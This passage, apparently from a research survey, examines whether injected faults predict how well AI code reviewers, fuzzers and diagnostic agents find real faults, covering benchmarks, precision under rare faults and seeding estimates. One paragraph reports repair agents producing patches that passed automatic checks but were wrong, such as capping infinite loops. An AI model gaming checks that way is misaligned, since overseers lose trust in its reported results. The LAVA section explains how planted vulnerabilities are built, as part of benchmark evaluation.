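Training on inserted bugs also helped with natural ones. CriticGPT was more accurate and complete than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. However, measuring performance only on inserted bugs would have overestimated the improvement.

Injected faults can make a review benchmark's scores too high or too low, depending on how the faults were made and selected. Faults made by a simple rule are likely to be easier to catch than real ones, and faults kept because a reviewer missed them are likely to be harder. Selecting faults that a reviewer missed may also distort rankings. If contractors keep the bugs that one critic misses, that critic will probably score worse than an equally good critic that wasn't used to select them.

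### Real faults in large changes

Hardware modules and chat answers are short compared with the changes that reviewers of ordinary software have to read. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, built a test from such changes by working backwards from SWE-bench's repair tasks:

1. They started with a developer's fix and looked up which earlier changes had last touched the lines it modified.
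2. They kept the task only if this led to a single pull request.
3. The reviewer reads that pull request as it was before anyone knew about the fault, and writes comments.
4. A judge model decides whether any comment describes the known fault.

On the 174 tasks in the verified set, the best systems, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the faults, averaged over three judge models. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1%. GPT-5-mini found only 23.4% before the researchers had it reread the change and look for bugs it had missed, so the result depends on how much work the reviewer does.

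These figures probably understate what current agents can do. The reviewers had no tools and couldn't run code, except possibly Gemini Code Assist, whose workings are undisclosed. Tracing a fault to the last change made to its line can also identify the wrong change. If a developer moved the booking site's cancellation rule to a new file, for example, this method would trace an existing fault in the rule to the move, and no reviewer could find the fault's origin in that pull request.

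*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* traces faults in a similar way for its benchmark, CRBugBench, but has a model check whether each change introduced the fault. Only 736 of 1,168 candidates passed. Pereira and colleagues describe no such check. If the same share of their pull requests (37%) were wrong, finding 33% of the listed faults would mean finding about 52% of those present. Their single-pull-request rule may remove some of these errors, so this is only a rough guide to their possible effect.

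In CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the faults that people discovered after merging, when only its five most important comments on each change were counted. It could explore the project and run code, but it ran code in fewer than one turn in ten. It also caught 79.6% of the faults that human reviewers had caught before merging. Faults that people catch in review are probably easier on average than those they miss, and the same probably holds for the ChatGPT bugs that raters had already noticed.

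Review agents did considerably worse on private company code, with drops of up to 25.5%. The private projects had far more faults that a reviewer can't infer from the changed lines alone. The private code also can't have been in the models' training data, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

Catch rates for real faults vary with how a benchmark is built, so there is no single rate to compare with a score on injected faults. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), which turns human reviewers' comments on pull requests into tests, reports that current agents identify about 40% of the problems those reviewers raised.

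### Why unmatched comparisons prove little

No comparably reliable benchmark seems to exist for injected faults in ordinary pull requests. The closest recent one comes from Qodo, a company that sells a code reviewer. Qodo's *Announcing $70M in Series B funding to lead the market* describes 580 issues inserted into 100 real merged pull requests, and reports that the company's own product did best, with an F1 score of 60.1%. F1 combines the catch rate with precision, which is the share of the reviewer's comments that are correct:

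```text
F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)
```

Qodo's 60% is an F1 score, so comparing it with the one-third in CR-Bench-v2 doesn't show that injected faults are nearly twice as easy to catch. An F1 of 60.1% is compatible with any catch rate from 43%, if every comment is correct, to 100%, if 43% of comments are correct. Qodo's inserted issues also include breaches of coding standards, and the two benchmarks use different projects and reviewers. In *AI code review benchmarks*, Qodo acknowledges that inserted issues may not match the defects developers naturally write.

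Testing the same reviewers on injected and real faults doesn't make the results comparable if the code changes also differ. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 100 injected bugs and 50 real bug-fix pull requests. The best model's F1 was 0.847 on the injected bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. The paper concludes that tests with only injected bugs overestimate reviewers' ability by an order of magnitude.

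The study can't separate the effect of using real faults from the effect of using long changes, because the injected and real examples hardly overlap in length. The median injected example was 5 lines long and the median real one was 117. Only ten of the 150 examples had between 10 and 50 lines, and judging by the researchers' selection rules, about eight of those were injected.

Another, more basic problem with the real examples is that the models may have been reviewing changes that removed a bug and losing points for not objecting to them. Kumar and colleagues collected pull requests that fix bugs and treated the lines each fix changed as the bug's location, but they describe no step that reverses the fixes. They acknowledge that their automatic labels may also include tidying unrelated to the bug. Any of this could produce an F1 near zero.

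These problems are common in research on code review. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 104 papers in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* and found that datasets vary widely in design and that evaluations seldom run code. Mahmud's 42 designs are a much smaller sample than any of these pull-request benchmarks, but they provide better evidence about injection itself because the design, specification and reviewer stay the same while the fault changes.

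### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

CR-Bench-v2 and CRBugBench credit a reviewer only if one of its comments describes the known fault. A reviewer that only answers "correct" or "buggy" can get credit without finding anything. In RTLReviewBench, GPT-4.1 called 98% of the faulty modules buggy, but also 59% of the correct ones. It judged both the faulty and the correct module correctly for only 40% of the designs.

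Mahmud therefore audited the explanations for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts on the main set. Two models from different companies were given the specification, both modules and the failing simulation, and classified each explanation as naming the real fault, describing a defect that didn't exist, or saying nothing specific. A third model settled disagreements, and a person confirmed 48 of the 50 explanations labelled as false claims.

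Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real fault, but the share varied a lot between reviewers:

| Reviewer | Faulty modules called buggy | Faulty modules called buggy for the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 41% |

In one design, the specification required everything to happen on a clock edge, but the faulty module could reset at any time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both received credit for calling it buggy, but they blamed a different line, which is legal in the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted that line but overlooked the reset, so it counted as having missed the fault.

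The audit covered the main set but not the mutants, so the counts of 28 missed real faults and nine missed mutants are based on verdicts alone. The true gap is larger than these counts indicate if wrong reasons were more common for real faults, and smaller if they were more common for mutants.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) uses a six-stage check to find errors, such as contradictions, in the reasoning of models that look for security vulnerabilities. These errors were about equally common behind correct and incorrect verdicts, so a correct verdict is little evidence of sound reasoning. This doesn't directly conflict with Mahmud's 94%, because a reviewer can name the right fault and still contradict itself while explaining it. The models also made the same kinds of mistake whether or not a vulnerability was present, which suggests that they were reacting to familiar patterns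 in the code.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and buggy versions of more than 700 short programming tasks. The models often rejected correct code, and they made more misjudgements when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix than when it asked only for a verdict.

Part of the reason may be that those prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. Mahmud tested the effect of this order separately with three models. Telling them to trace the code step by step after giving a verdict lowered accuracy by about one point on average. Moving the explanation before the verdict raised it by eight points, and combining the two changes raised it by 13. In 15 cases under the original order, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. All 15 verdicts were correct when the explanation came first.

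Having GPT-4.1 explain and trace the code before answering cut its false alarms from 59% to 19%, but raised the share of faults it missed from 2% to 9%. Some of its earlier catches probably came from flagging most code, whether or not it was faulty. Two benchmarks could therefore report different catch rates for the same model and faults if one asks for the explanation before the answer and the other asks for it after.

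### A matched test for ordinary software

Researchers could adapt the hardware comparison to ordinary pull requests. They would need a change that introduced a real fault and a reliable repair for it. Working the repair into the original change gives a correct version, and injecting a fault into that gives the third. For the change that created the booking site's database and cancellation rule, the versions might be:

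| Version | Venue's time zone | Cancellation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault | Discarded | `>= 14` |
| Correct | Kept | `>= 14` |
| Injected fault | Kept | `> 14` |

All three versions would have the same description and nearly the same length, and the reviewer would see each one in a fresh session. A catch would count only if a comment identified the fault. People would also have to check the comments on the correct version, since a large change may contain other faults that nobody has noticed.

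To test the level claim, the researchers would compare one reviewer's catch rates on the real and injected versions. Testing the ranking claim requires several reviewers and enough missed faults of each kind to rank the reviewers, which the hardware study didn't have. To test the improvement claim, the researchers could train a reviewer on injected faults from other projects and measure its catch rates on both versions before and after training. They would also check that the reviewer hadn't just started to object more often.

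Researchers could also inject several faults into the same change, each made in a different way, such as a random mutant, a bug that a model wrote on request, and a bug kept because another reviewer missed it. They could then measure how far the catch rate for each method is above or below the rate for the real fault. New or private projects would be best for this, because the reviewer won't have seen their fixes in training.

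## False alarms, rare faults and estimates of what a reviewer missed

People who use a reviewer see only its alarms, so they need to know its precision, the share of those alarms that are correct. Precision depends on how common faults are as well as on the reviewer. In test sets made by injection, usually half the programs are faulty, because the evaluator keeps the working original of every program it breaks. Faults are much rarer in ordinary code.

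### What an alarm is worth

If c is the catch rate, f the false alarm rate and p the prevalence, then:

```text
precision = c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p))
```

The top line is the share of all items that are faulty and flagged. The bottom line adds those that are correct and flagged. In the hardware review benchmark, Mahmud found that Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 96.5% of the faulty modules and flagged 1.8% of the correct ones. If it reviewed 20,000 modules at those rates, its precision would depend on how many were faulty:

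| Faulty modules | Faults caught | Correct modules flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (one in 2) | 9,650 | 180 | 98% |
| 2,000 (one in 10) | 1,930 | 324 | 86% |
| 200 (one in 100) | 193 | 356 | 35% |
| 10 (one in 2,000) | about 10 | 360 | under 3% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in every row, and its alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.965/0.018, or about 54. Even odds become 54 to 1, so a fault is close to certain. Odds of 1 to 1,999 become 54 to 1,999, so the alarm is almost certainly false.

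When faults are rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the last few points of catch rate. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught every faulty module in the same benchmark but flagged 13.2% of the correct ones. Its precision would be 88% if half the modules were faulty, but only 7% if one in 100 were, a fifth of Claude Haiku 5.5's precision at that fault rate. More realistic injected faults wouldn't help an evaluator notice this, because the false alarm rate is measured only on correct code.

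Small test sets also give imprecise estimates of low false alarm rates. The 1.8% rate comes from two false alarms on 114 correct modules, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 6.2%. If one module in 100 is faulty, the reviewer's precision could therefore be between 14% and 82%. If one in 2,000 is faulty, a reviewer needs a false alarm rate of about 0.05% for half of its alarms to be right. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an evaluator would need to test about 6,000 correct modules without a false alarm.

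### A detector trained on injected bugs

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, measured the effects of injection and prevalence one after the other. They trained a small neural network on correct Python functions and on copies into which they had injected a wrong variable name, then tested it on three sets:

1. On a half-faulty set with bugs injected the same way, the detector was nearly perfect.
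2. They replaced the injected bugs with real ones from GitHub. Precision fell by 7 points and the catch rate by 56.
3. They added a large amount of correct code, to imitate the proportions in real projects. Precision was now 3%.

The change from injected to real bugs is the more damaging result for injection, because nothing else changed and the detector lost most of its ability to find bugs. Precision hardly fell because half the set was still faulty. If a detector flags 5% of correct functions and half of all functions are faulty, halving its catch rate from 90% to 45% lowers its precision only from 95% to 90%.

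How rare faults are depends on what one counts. He and colleagues cite an estimate of one buggy program for about 2,000 correct ones, but the test set behind their main results has a higher rate, with 336 buggy functions among 61,875, or one in 184. Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, cite a typical level of 1 to 10 faults per 1,000 lines of released software. Spread evenly over 20-line functions, that would be between one function in 50 and one in 5. This figure covers faults of every kind, while the detector that He and colleagues tested looked for a single narrow kind of bug. Pull requests are longer than functions, so a larger share of them will contain a fault. An evaluator therefore has to state the prevalence for the same unit and the same kinds of fault that the reviewer will handle.

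The remedy that He and colleagues propose is to train in two phases. In the first, the detector sees about 147,000 injected bugs and as many correct functions, which teaches it what bugs of this type look like. In the second, it sees only 626 real bugs among about 119,000 correct functions. The table compares this with other ways of using the same material, again for wrong variable names:

| Training | Precision | Catch rate |
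|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only, half the functions faulty | 3% | 35% |
| Real bugs only, faults rare | flagged nothing | 0% |
| Both sets mixed together | 6% | 24% |
| Injected bugs, then more injected bugs with faults rare | 36% | 6% |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs with faults rare | 65% | 14% |

The detector trained only on injected bugs raised about 3,500 alarms, of which 119 were correct. The two-phase detector raised 71 alarms, of which 46 were correct. It found fewer than half as many bugs, but a developer could read all 71 alarms in an afternoon.

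Part of the gain comes from making the detector flag code less readily, which training on data where injected bugs are rare can also do. But using real bugs instead of injected ones in the second phase nearly doubled the precision and more than doubled the catch rate. The remedy reduced the catch rate much less for wrong operators, the kind of fault closest to `> 14`. Their catch rate fell from 49% to 44%, while precision rose from 10% to 52%.

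He et al. ran the wrong-variable detector on 1,118 other projects and read 100 of its 427 warnings. Fifty were bugs and ten were flaws in code quality, such as unused variables. The combined 60% is close to the 65% precision on the test set, so a test set with real bugs in realistic proportions predicted performance on new code fairly well.

### Current models on live projects

That detector was tiny by today's standards and had to classify every function it read. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two general coding agents on 24 actively maintained projects or parts of projects, including pieces of the Linux kernel. Nobody had planted vulnerabilities in this code, so they occurred at their natural rate. The researchers looked for one type of vulnerability in each project. They also ran the agents on 265 known vulnerabilities to measure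 catch rates.

| Agent | Known vulnerabilities caught | Warnings on live projects | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 62% | 44 | 9 (20%) |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 131 | 103 (79%) |

Claude Code caught more of the known vulnerabilities, but four in five of its warnings on live code were false. In one case, it reported a memory leak because a function could return without releasing some memory, but overlooked that the calling function released it. Codex's share of false warnings was 9% in C and C++ and 32% in Java. These shares are based on few warnings, and Codex itself judged which warnings were right. But people checked up to five warnings with each verdict for each tool and project, which should include all of Codex's own warnings. They agreed with 94% of the verdicts they checked.

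Codex's precision of 80% is compatible with the calculation for one fault in 2,000 because Codex doesn't have to judge every function. It searches a project and reports two warnings on average, so its false alarm rate per function must be very low. We can infer little about an agent that can leave most of the code without a verdict from a false alarm rate measured by requiring one on each of 114 modules.

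Anthropic reports even higher precision for its model Claude Mythos Preview, which searched open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Experts, mostly from outside security firms, assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and 90.6% were valid. But according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidates by late May. If the experts started with the most convincing candidates, precision on the rest will be lower. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* similarly argues that showcased examples may be unrepresentative when the false alarm rate of the unfiltered output is unknown.

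Some apparent false alarms also turn out to be correct. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six current models and short Python and Java programs. When asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 16.0% of the programs still labelled correct after an audit with stronger tests. Farrag then searched for inputs that would make the rejected programs fail. This search and related checks found defects in 79 of the 424 programs labelled correct, though some failed only on extreme numbers. With corrected labels, the false alarm rate was 5.9%. If one program in ten were faulty, 59% of alarms would be false at the uncorrected rate and 35% at the corrected rate.

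Injection makes this mistake easy to make, because the evaluator assumes the original program is correct. In a test built from the booking site, the unmutated file with `>= 14` would be labelled correct. If a reviewer flagged it for mishandling Auckland, the test would count a false alarm, even though that is the only real fault in the file. Farrag concentrated on programs that at least one model had rejected, so some programs may still be labelled correct despite faults that every model missed.

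### Estimating what nobody found

Li and colleagues could count false warnings on live projects by checking the warnings, but they had no way to count the vulnerabilities that both agents missed. In the 1970s, the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed estimating the number of missed faults by planting known faults in a program and seeing what share of them a tester finds. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to Mills's internal memoranda and traces the method to capture-recapture counts of wildlife. Biologists catch some fish, tag them and put them back. If a fifth of the next catch has tags, the tagged fish are probably about a fifth of the population. In Mills's version, the planted faults take the place of the tagged fish.

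Suppose an evaluator seeds S faults and the reviewer finds s of them, along with r real faults. The unknown is R, the total number of real faults. If the reviewer finds real and seeded faults equally easily, it finds about the same share of each:

```text
r / R = s / S,   so   R = S × r / s
```

The number of missed real faults is then R − r. In the report's example, adapted here to seeding, a program has 80 real faults and 20 seeded ones. A tester finds 25 faults, six of them seeded, so the estimate is 20 × 19/6, or about 63 real faults. If five of the 25 were seeded, the estimate would be exactly 80, and if four were, it would be 105. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to put confidence limits on such estimates.

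Only confirmed faults should count towards r. If a reviewer has a precision of 3% and the evaluator counts every alarm as a real fault, the estimate will be more than 30 times too high.

Confidence limits account for chance, but they still assume that seeded and real faults are equally easy to find. The Air Force report warns that if some real faults are inherently hard to find, the method will underestimate the number of real faults, because the tester is in effect sampling only the easier ones. Seeded faults that are harder to find than real ones, such as the bugs OpenAI's contractors chose because a critic missed them, would make the estimate too high.

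The method also works without seeding, by letting two reviewers search independently and treating one reviewer's finds as the tagged fish. This avoids artificial faults but can't detect a blind spot that both reviewers share. In Mahmud's benchmark of 114 faulty modules, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 110 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 113, including all of those 110. The estimate is 110 × 113/110, or 113 faults, which implies that nothing is left to find, but both models had missed the one remaining module.

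### Nine missed faults or twenty-eight

Mahmud's comparison of mutants and real faults in the same designs makes it possible to check a seeding estimate against the truth. The twelve reviewers together gave 504 verdicts on mutants and 504 on real faults. They caught the mutant 495 times and the real fault 476 times. Someone who knew only the results for mutants and the 476 catches would calculate:

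```text
R      = 504 × 476 / 495 = 485
missed = 485 − 476       = 9
```

The reviewers had actually missed 28 real faults. The estimate would also look misleadingly precise, because Mahmud's 95% interval for the miss rate on mutants, 0.8% to 3.4%, translates into 4 to 17 missed real faults. Adding more mutants would narrow this interval without correcting the estimate.

Lloyd and colleagues note that seeding can still work when real and seeded faults differ in how easy they are to find, provided that the ratio between them is known and constant. An evaluator could estimate a ratio from a small calibration set of real faults whose location people already know:

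```text
k = catch rate on known real faults / catch rate on seeded faults
R = r / (k × s / S)
```

Suppose the reviewers catch 94 of 100 known real faults and 98.2% of mutants in the same code. Then k is 0.94/0.982, or 0.957. For the 476 catches, R = 476/(0.957 × 0.982), or about 506, so the corrected estimate is 30 missed faults. The mutant catch rate cancels out here because it is the same in both sets of code. Mutants are useful when the new code is harder. If the reviewers caught only 90% of the mutants there, the assumed catch rate for real faults would fall to 86%.

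The correction's accuracy is limited by the small number of misses used to calculate it. The table shows how the estimate depends on the size of the calibration set, using invented results for the two smaller sets and Mahmud's miss rate for the largest. The ranges reflect only uncertainty in the miss rate on known real faults.

| Known real faults reviewed | Missed | Estimated misses among the new faults | 95% range |
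|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 25 | 1 to 158 |
| 100 | 6 | 30 | 11 to 69 |
| 504 | 28 | 28 | 18 to 41 |

With 20 known faults, there is also almost a one-in-three chance that the reviewers catch them all, and the corrected estimate would then be that they missed nothing. A hundred known faults are enough to show that the true number is probably higher than nine, but not whether it is 15 or 60. The ranges are also too narrow if several reviewers read the same fault, since they may all miss a hard one. For example, a hundred verdicts from twelve reviewers could cover just nine faults.

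The choice of calibration faults matters as much as their number. Faults that people caught in review are the easiest to collect, but the CRBugBench results suggest that they are also easier to find than the faults reviewers missed. Calibrating on the caught faults would therefore make k too high and the estimate of missed faults too low. Faults that customers reported are a better choice, because they include faults like the Auckland one, which everyone who read the code missed.

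## Injected vulnerabilities, service outages and agent errors

Security researchers plant known faults, as Mills did, to measure what share of a program's vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker can exploit) a tool misses. Researchers also inject outages into online services and mistakes into agents' work. They do this mainly to test diagnosis, because an evaluator has to know the true cause to mark an answer.

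### How LAVA plants a vulnerability

In 2016, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, in *LAVA*, presented a tool that plants vulnerabilities in C programs automatically:

1. LAVA runs the program on an ordinary input file and tracks where each byte of the file goes.
2. It picks out bytes that the program loads but barely uses, so that changing them doesn't alter what the program does.
3. It finds a later operation that reads or writes memory.
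4. It adds code that corrupts this operation if the unused bytes hold one particular value.
5. It compiles the program and confirms that a file containing that value makes it crash.

Here is a line of code before and after:

```c
memcpy(d, s, n + c);
memcpy(d + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, s, n + c);
```

The function `memcpy` copies data to the address `d`, and `b` holds four bytes from the input file. For almost every file, the comparison gives 0 and the line works as before. If `b` holds 0x6c617661, the character codes for "lava", the comparison gives 1 and the program starts writing at an address about 1.8 billion bytes past the right one.

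Security researchers often search for such bugs with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and record which ones crash it. A fuzzer that guesses four bytes at random has one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting the right value. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues planted 2,265 of these bugs in four small Unix programs, a collection called LAVA-M. They gave two leading tools five hours per program, and together the tools found 41 of the bugs.

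But the bugs all follow one pattern, and tools soon exploited it. By 2018, according to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, LAVA's developers had shown that fairly simple techniques could find every bug in LAVA-M. One technique is to split the four-byte comparison into four single-byte comparisons. A fuzzer that can detect when each byte is right then needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses. Another is to extract the constants from the program and try each one as input.

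In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) measured how such a list of constants affected the fuzzer AFL. In 24-hour runs, AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs without the list and 655 with it. Bundt and colleagues note that real bugs rarely depend so directly on a constant in the code, so most of this gain would probably not carry over to them. A developer who tuned a fuzzer on planted bugs could therefore see a large improvement that does little to help it find real ones.

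### Fuzzers on planted and real bugs

Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers for a total of 83 years of processor time, on LAVA-M and on 16 programs from a bug-finding competition called Rode0day. Most of the Rode0day bugs came from newer versions of LAVA. Three of the programs also contained real vulnerabilities that people had already reported publicly, which allows a comparison within the same software:

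| Program | Planted bugs found | Known real bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| file (identifies file types) | 72 of 72 | 0 of 4 |
| SQLite (a database) | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |
| tcpdump (reads network traffic) | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |

Together, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs and none of the 50 real ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because most of the real bugs corrupt memory but crash the program only when a memory checker is running, and the experiment didn't use one. At least 17 of the tcpdump bugs also require command-line options that the fuzzers never set. In a later experiment that Bundt and colleagues mention, improved versions of two fuzzers occasionally found three of the four real bugs in the program file.

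Some of the difference seems to come from where the bugs are. LAVA can only plant a bug along the path the program took in a recorded run. Of the 204 planted bugs, 172 were at most one step (a jump from one block of code to the next) away from code that fuzzers typically reach within an hour. To reach two of the real bugs in `file`, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions beyond that easily reached code. In SQLite, no fuzzer ever reached a third of the code blocks run by the inputs known to trigger the real bugs.

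The level claim fails for these three programs, but the size of the gap also depends on how thoroughly people had already tested the software. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had fuzzed `file` continuously for years, so the easy real bugs were probably already gone, while the planted bugs were new. In a program that nobody had fuzzed, the real bugs would probably be easier to find.

The experiment can't test the ranking claim because none of the eight fuzzers found any of the real bugs, which leaves no ranking to compare with the one from planted bugs. On the planted bugs, QSYM, a fuzzer that also solves equations to work out which input would reach a given line, found the most in 10 of the 16 Rode0day programs.

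Real bugs can be used to rank fuzzers only if the fuzzers can find some of them. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) put 118 real bugs from past reports back into recent versions of seven programs. It also attached a small check to each bug to record when a fuzzer runs the faulty code and when an input meets the conditions for a failure. A bug can therefore count as triggered even if the program doesn't crash.

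In *The Impact of Magma* (2026), Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues describe a newer version of Magma with 127 bugs. Three fuzzers ran for 24 hours and together triggered 43 of them. AFL++ triggered 40, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. For another 34 bugs, a fuzzer ran the faulty code but never with an input that made it fail, much as Paterson and colleagues found with test suites.

The programs and fuzzer versions differ from those in the earlier experiment, but a rate of one in three makes it more likely that the setup partly caused the zero. Magma also ranks fuzzers on real bugs. Planting LAVA bugs in Magma's programs and running the same fuzzers on both kinds of bug could test the ranking claim.

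Real bugs need more upkeep than planted ones. After an update to the programs in Magma, 57 of its 138 real bugs no longer fitted the changed code and needed reworking or removal. LAVA, by contrast, can plant a new bug in the Unix utility `file` in about 15 seconds.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for automated systems that find and patch vulnerabilities. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source projects in C and Java. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, most written by hand and modelled on past ones, so that the models could not have seen them in training. The projects also contained vulnerabilities that nobody had planted.

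DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give a later count of the real vulnerabilities:

| | Planted | Real, official count | Real, later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the code | 63 | unknown | unknown |
| At least one system found it | 54 | 18 | 25 |
| At least one system patched it | 43 | 11 | 12 |

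Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%). They also found 25 real ones, but nobody knows how many the projects contained. Mills's method assumes that the systems found the same share of both kinds, which gives an estimate of 25 × 63/54, or about 29, real vulnerabilities. The systems would then have missed only four in about 54 million lines of code, which is hard to believe, since the planted ones were probably easier to find.

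Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing alone could expose 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, partly because the organisers had meant some of them to test patching rather than discovery. A few were backdoors that the organisers had marked with the word "flag". Thirty vulnerabilities, some of them also easy to fuzz, came in a recent code change that the system had to examine. These changes were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while changes without a planted vulnerability ran from 3,200 lines to over a million, so a short change strongly suggested that one had been planted. The real vulnerabilities had survived in well-known projects, many of which OSS-Fuzz had been testing for years.

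The systems patched 80% of the planted vulnerabilities they discovered and 61% of the real ones in the official count, but these rates are hard to compare. Most of the planted vulnerabilities were in C, and Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* shows that results for the real ones differed sharply by language. The systems patched 11 of 12 in Java and none of six in C, though the project's own developers had already found and fixed one of those six in parallel. With so few real vulnerabilities, a few more in either language would change the 61% a lot.

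The number of patches counted as correct also depends on how carefully someone checks them. Zhang and colleagues gave two repair agents the planted vulnerabilities along with inputs that triggered them. The agents produced 110 patches that passed every automatic check, and experts judged 46 of these wrong. For example, some patches for infinite loops just stopped the loop after a fixed number of iterations.

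These totals combine seven systems, so they don't give the success rate of any one agent. The systems ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and current agents would probably do better on both kinds of vulnerability.

The contest offers slightly more evidence about ranking. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, against 219 for the runner-up, and according to Carney it also found the most real vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in points to reliability. The second- and third-placed systems nearly stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. A system that keeps running all week has more time to find vulnerabilities, so reliability could explain Team Atlanta's lead in both points and real vulnerabilities.

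After the final, DARPA paid the teams to look for real vulnerabilities in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, credits Team Atlanta with 25 and a team called 42-b3yond-6ug with 22. The second team had lost most of its points for patches to a bug in its submission software and come sixth in the final, but it had come second to Team Atlanta on points for finding vulnerabilities. For these two teams, the discovery score predicted later success better than the overall score did. The example shows how much the choice of score matters, though two teams that each chose their own projects can't establish a ranking.

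Between the 2024 semifinal and the final, the share of planted vulnerabilities that the systems found rose from 37% to 86%. The number of real vulnerabilities they found rose from one to 18, while the number of projects rose from five to 28, so they also found more per project. However, the final had larger budgets, gave teams more freedom and used different projects, so the gains weren't necessarily due to better systems.

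### Outages in running services

Large online services usually consist of many small programs, called microservices, that send each other requests. Suppose the booking site has separate services for web pages, bookings and payments. To inject an outage, an evaluator runs a copy of the site with simulated customers, then gives the payment service too little processor time. Payments slow down, bookings time out while waiting for them, and customers see error pages. The agent or diagnostic tool has to name the service at fault from the site's measurements and logs. AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks for language-model agents, use injected outages like this one and also score agents on repairing them.

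Many older diagnostic methods infer a graph of which measurements influence which others, then trace a failure back through it to a likely origin. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice System based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) compares 21 diagnostic methods using six synthetic datasets and four datasets from three microservice systems built for benchmarking. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), which includes a version of this study, warns that results on synthetic data may not reflect performance in real systems.

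Injecting faults into a running system removes only part of the problem with synthetic data. A test system still differs from a company's live service, and starving a program of processor time differs from the accidents that cause most real outages. Real outages probably also have more varied causes. *RCAEval* (2024), a collection of failures for testing diagnostic methods, has 735 cases but only 11 types of fault. A method that learned to recognise those 11 types could score well and still fail to diagnose an outage with another cause.

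Injected outages may also be too easy to diagnose for a benchmark to separate good methods from bad ones. One simple rule is to blame the service whose measurements changed most. If the evaluator has starved the payment service of processor time, its processor graph jumps and the rule gives the right answer. But if a faulty update makes the booking service resend every payment request a hundred times, the payment service's measurements still change most, even though the booking service is at fault. If a benchmark contains only outages of the first kind, the simple rule will do as well as an elaborate method, and the scores can't show which would do better on the second kind. An evaluator can check for this by including the simple rule in every comparison and reporting separately on outages where it fails.

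Evaluators could test whether scores on injected outages carry over to real ones by running the same methods on incident records, the reports and measurements that companies keep after an outage. This would test the level and ranking claims for diagnosis, but the causes in incident reports are less certain. An injected outage has one cause, which the evaluator knows, while an incident report gives somebody's judgement of the cause and may name several. Companies also mostly write reports about outages that somebody noticed. The Auckland fault changes no measurement that a monitoring system would normally watch, so it might never appear in the records.

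An evaluator can't use records of past outages to test repair, because an agent can't restart a service that failed last year. The evaluator would have to recreate the outage on a test system, much as Magma puts old bugs back into current programs. The warning about synthetic data is a reason to doubt the level claim, but studies that use only artificial data and test systems can't establish any of the three claims for real outages.

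### Mistakes in the logs of agents

When a team of agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Some researchers use a language model to read the log and answer this. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced a test set called Who and When, calls the answer the decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it by asking what would have happened otherwise:

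```text
step i is decisive if the run failed, but correcting step i
    and continuing from there would have led to success
the right answer is the earliest decisive step
```

Suppose four agents try to fix the booking site after the Auckland complaint:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks why the site refused the customer |
| 2 | Searcher | Reports, wrongly, that the site counts days in the venue's time zone |
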